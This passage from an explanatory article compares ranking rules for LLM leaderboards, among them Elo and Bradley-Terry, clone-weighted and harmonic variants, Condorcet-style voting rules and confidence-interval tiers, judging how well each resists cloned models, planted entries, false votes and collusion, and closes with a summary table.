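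Marris and colleagues tested deviation ratings on LiveBench, which scores models on 18 tasks. Four models with different strengths tied for first: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers couldn't use Chatbot Arena's votes because the method needs results for every model on every prompt, and each vote compares only two models.

An experiment with a related method shows how this can stop strategic prompting. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) compared Elo with the team's equilibrium ratings on 17 models, using 500 ArenaHard prompts and Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. The team then added up to 500 copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro itself did badly. Gemini fell from first place to well down the list under Elo but stayed first under the equilibrium ratings. Liu and colleagues warn that Gemini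 may have favoured its own answers, so the order of the models means little, but that doesn't affect the comparison between the two methods.

The experiment needed eight judgments per prompt for each pair of models, or about 544,000 in total. The same design with 300 models would need about 179 million, far more than human voters have given Arena.

Ignoring repeated prompts may also be undesirable. If a million people ask for help with a cover letter and one asks about medieval falconry, most readers would want the cover letter request to count for more. Lanctot and colleagues reject invariance to repeated prompts because it prevents the operator from giving important tasks more weight. Liu and colleagues answer that a leaderboard open to anyone needs protection against repeated prompts as well as repeated models. Whether to ignore repetition depends largely on whether it reflects real demand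 or manipulation, which is often impossible to tell from the prompts alone.

### Reweighting Bradley-Terry

An operator could also keep Bradley-Terry and change how much each result counts.

Procaccia and colleagues weight alternatives to protect the ranking against near-copies. They place all possible alternatives in a space where similar ones are close together, then weight each entered alternative by the share of the space that is nearer to it than to any other entry. When fitting the ranking, they multiply each result by the weights of both alternatives, so two near-copies together have roughly the influence that one would have had.

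They illustrate this with three corners of a square, which have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. A new entry close to the last corner gets 0.395 and leaves that corner only 0.025. Together the two have 0.42, slightly more than the corner had alone, and the other two corners' weights fall a little. In the earlier example with D, E and F, an exact copy of F would share F's weight, and D would keep its lead.

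The proof assumes that the recorded win rates match the true ones and that every voter gives similar ratings to similar alternatives. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) states the second condition as a requirement that win rates not change sharply when an answer changes slightly. Procaccia and colleagues tested the method only on descriptions of Paris, and a language model simulated the voters. Adding near-copies changed the favourite topic from romance to art under the ordinary fit but had little effect under the weighted one.

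To use this on a leaderboard, the operator would have to measure how similar two models are. A provider could then disguise a copy by changing its style. An unusual planted entry could gain influence, because a model with no close neighbours gets a large weight.

#### Harmonic weights

Fleisig and colleagues designed harmonic Bradley-Terry specifically against planted entries. It first ranks the models by how many rivals they beat head to head. The model in place r then gets the weight

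w = (1 − β) + β / r

and its wins count in proportion to that weight in an otherwise ordinary Bradley-Terry fit. With β = 0, every win counts the same. With β = 0.75, the weights are 1 for first place, 0.625 for second and 0.325 for tenth.

They repeated their attack with up to ten planted copies on the set of Arena votes on 55 models. For each model, they recorded the largest gain in places that planted entries could produce:

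| β | Average over all models | Largest for any model | Agreement with the ordinary ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.74 | 15 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 2.74 | 14 | 0.993 |
| 0.5 | 2.63 | 10 | 0.974 |
| 0.75 | 2.81 | 8 | 0.946 |
| 1 | 4.39 | 12 | 0.852 |

Fleisig and colleagues prefer β = 0.75, which cuts the largest gain from 15 places to 8. The average gain rises slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81, so the rule prevents the most extreme jumps but does little to stop ordinary ones. They chose β using the same votes they used to report the result, so another set of votes might favour a different value.

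The rule also changes the ranking when nobody is cheating. An agreement of 0.946 means that about 40 of the 1,485 pairs of models swap places. The largest effect is probably at the top. If the fit multiplies each win by the winner's weight, as the description suggests, first place gets an advantage over second worth about 80 Elo points. Neighbouring models on Arena are about three points apart, so the preliminary ranking would largely decide the final order, and a manipulator would try to change the preliminary ranking instead.

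Elections offer some evidence that a harmonic Borda count resists manipulation better than the ordinary one. Kiribati has used the ordinary count, and Nauru uses a harmonic version in which a voter's second choice gets 1/2 point and the third choice gets 1/3. Fleisig and colleagues cite research that found people tried the same tactics in both countries, but with much less success in Nauru. They leave the harmonic rule's effect on false votes in an arena for future work.

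### Leaderboards that combine many tasks

A leaderboard that combines tasks faces the same problem, with tasks in place of voters. Lanctot and colleagues' 2023 paper gives an example with three competitors and five events:

| Number of events | Order |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | A, B, C |
| 1 | A, C, B |
| 2 | C, A, B |
| 1 | B, C, A |

A and C tie for the best average place, 1.8. C finishes ahead of A in three of the five events, so C wins if B withdraws. A therefore ties with C only because B takes part, even though B doesn't affect how either of them performs.

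B couldn't have done this if all five events had produced the same order, but then four of them would have been redundant. Zhang and Hardt (2024) describe this as an inherent trade-off between diversity and stability. Fleisig and colleagues summarise Zhang and Hardt's result as showing that adding irrelevant models can change the overall order on benchmarks that combine rankings. An operator who adds tasks to cover more abilities may therefore also make planted entries more effective.

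Averaging the scores themselves avoids the problem, since adding a model doesn't change the other models' averages. But the scores need a common scale, or a game scored in thousands of points will outweigh a test scored from 0 to 100. If the operator rescales each task by its best and worst results, a new model can change the scale and therefore the other models' averages.

Lanctot and colleagues propose treating each task's ranking as a ballot and applying a voting rule. The scores then don't need a common scale, and the operator can give some tasks more weight. C wins the five events under a Condorcet-consistent rule. Deviation ratings instead ignore duplicates and give more influence to tasks that separate the strongest models.

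*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses soft Condorcet optimisation to combine results from 19 games in one evaluation and 360 in another. Sixteen candidates can be ordered in about 21 trillion ways, so an exhaustive search for the Kemeny order is impractical.

### Tiers and ties

An operator could also publish less precise results by letting models tie in the ranking. Chatbot Arena's ranks allow no ties, but Hays and colleagues suggest using confidence intervals to assign them. Voters can already declare a tie between two models, and Arena counts it as half a win for each when fitting its scores, as Huang, Shen and colleagues describe.

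Treating models as tied whenever their intervals overlap doesn't always sort them into clear tiers. Suppose neighbouring models are three points apart and every score has a margin of ten points either way. First place overlaps with seventh and seventh overlaps with thirteenth, but first doesn't overlap with thirteenth. One solution is to put every model that overlaps with the leader in the top tier, which would contain seven models in this example.

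Inside that tier, a provider gains nothing from a small manipulation that moves its model from fifth place to fourth. But the eighth model, which trails the leader by 21 points, needs to gain only slightly more than one point to share first place. With 10,000 battles, it would need about 30 added wins to do so. Under a strict ranking, it would need almost 90 to climb one place. Tiers therefore give fewer providers a reason to manipulate, but those just below a border have much more to gain.

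Treating models with overlapping intervals as tied also favors models with few votes, because their intervals are wider. A model with 1,000 battles has a margin of more than 20 points, so it could be in eleventh place and still share the top tier. With 10,000 battles, it would have to be in the top seven. A provider could exploit this by replacing a model with a fresh copy before the original received many votes.

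The operator could instead assign tiers by the lower end of each model's interval. New models would then start low and rise as votes came in, which removes the reward for having few votes. But false votes would help a model in two ways, by raising its score and by narrowing its interval. Requiring a minimum number of votes for the top tier would be simpler, although it would delay recognition for a new model that is the best.

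### The rules side by side

The proofs about copies all assume either that a copy has the same results as the original or that the recorded win rates are accurate. On an arena, each copy collects its own votes and may rank higher by luck, and none of these rules removes that advantage. You-Rank-We-Rank is meant to address this problem.

None of the rules is immune to false votes either. The impossibility theorems cover the rules that don't use randomness. A maximal lottery does use it, but it isn't strategy-proof, because it gives a Condorcet winner a greater chance of winning than any strategy-proof rule can. The table therefore shows whether anyone has measured the effect of false votes in simulations with real arena data.

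The table's collusion figures assume that each pair of models plays one match, with no draws. Under any rule that always chooses a Condorcet winner (a model that beats every other), two colluding models can in some tournaments raise their joint chance of winning by at least 1/3, a lower bound from Schneider and colleagues. If the rule is also deterministic, the bound is 1. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and the rule chooses A. If B loses to C on purpose, C has beaten both others and must win, so the joint chance of B and C rises from zero to one. The same argument works whichever of the three the rule chooses.

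A ranking is auditable if an outsider with all the pairwise results could confirm it. Protection against planted models is "partial" if a planted model can't displace a Condorcet winner without beating it. For Nash averaging and deviation ratings, the entries on planted models and collusion apply to head-to-head results without separate tasks. For soft Condorcet optimisation, those entries apply only if the method finds the best solution.

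| Rule | False votes | Clones | Planted entries | Collusion | Auditability | Run on arena votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bradley-Terry | Measured: gains up to 20 places | Proved: vulnerable | Measured: gains up to 15 places | Proved: close to 1 | Proved: easy | Yes |
| Copeland | Unknown | Proved: vulnerable | Proved: partial | Proved: close to 1 | Proved: easy | Yes |
| Ranked pairs | Unknown | Proved: protected | Proved: partial | Proved: 1 | Proved: easy | No known test |
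| Kemeny | Unknown | Proved: vulnerable | Proved: partial | Proved: 1 | Proved: hard with many models | No known test |
| Maximal lotteries | Unknown | Proved: protected | Proved: partial | Proved: at least 1/3 | Proved: easy | Yes |
| Nash averaging, deviation ratings | Unknown | Proved: protected | Proved: partial | Proved: at least 1/3 | Proved: easy | No known test |
| Soft Condorcet optimisation | Unknown | Proved: vulnerable | Proved: partial | Proved: at least 1/3 | Unknown: may miss the best solution | No known test |
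| Clone-weighted likelihood | Unknown | Proved: protected | Proved: vulnerable | Unknown | Unknown: depends on the similarity measure | No known test |
| Harmonic Bradley-Terry | Unknown | Unknown | Measured: gains up to 8 places | Unknown | Proved: easy | Yes |
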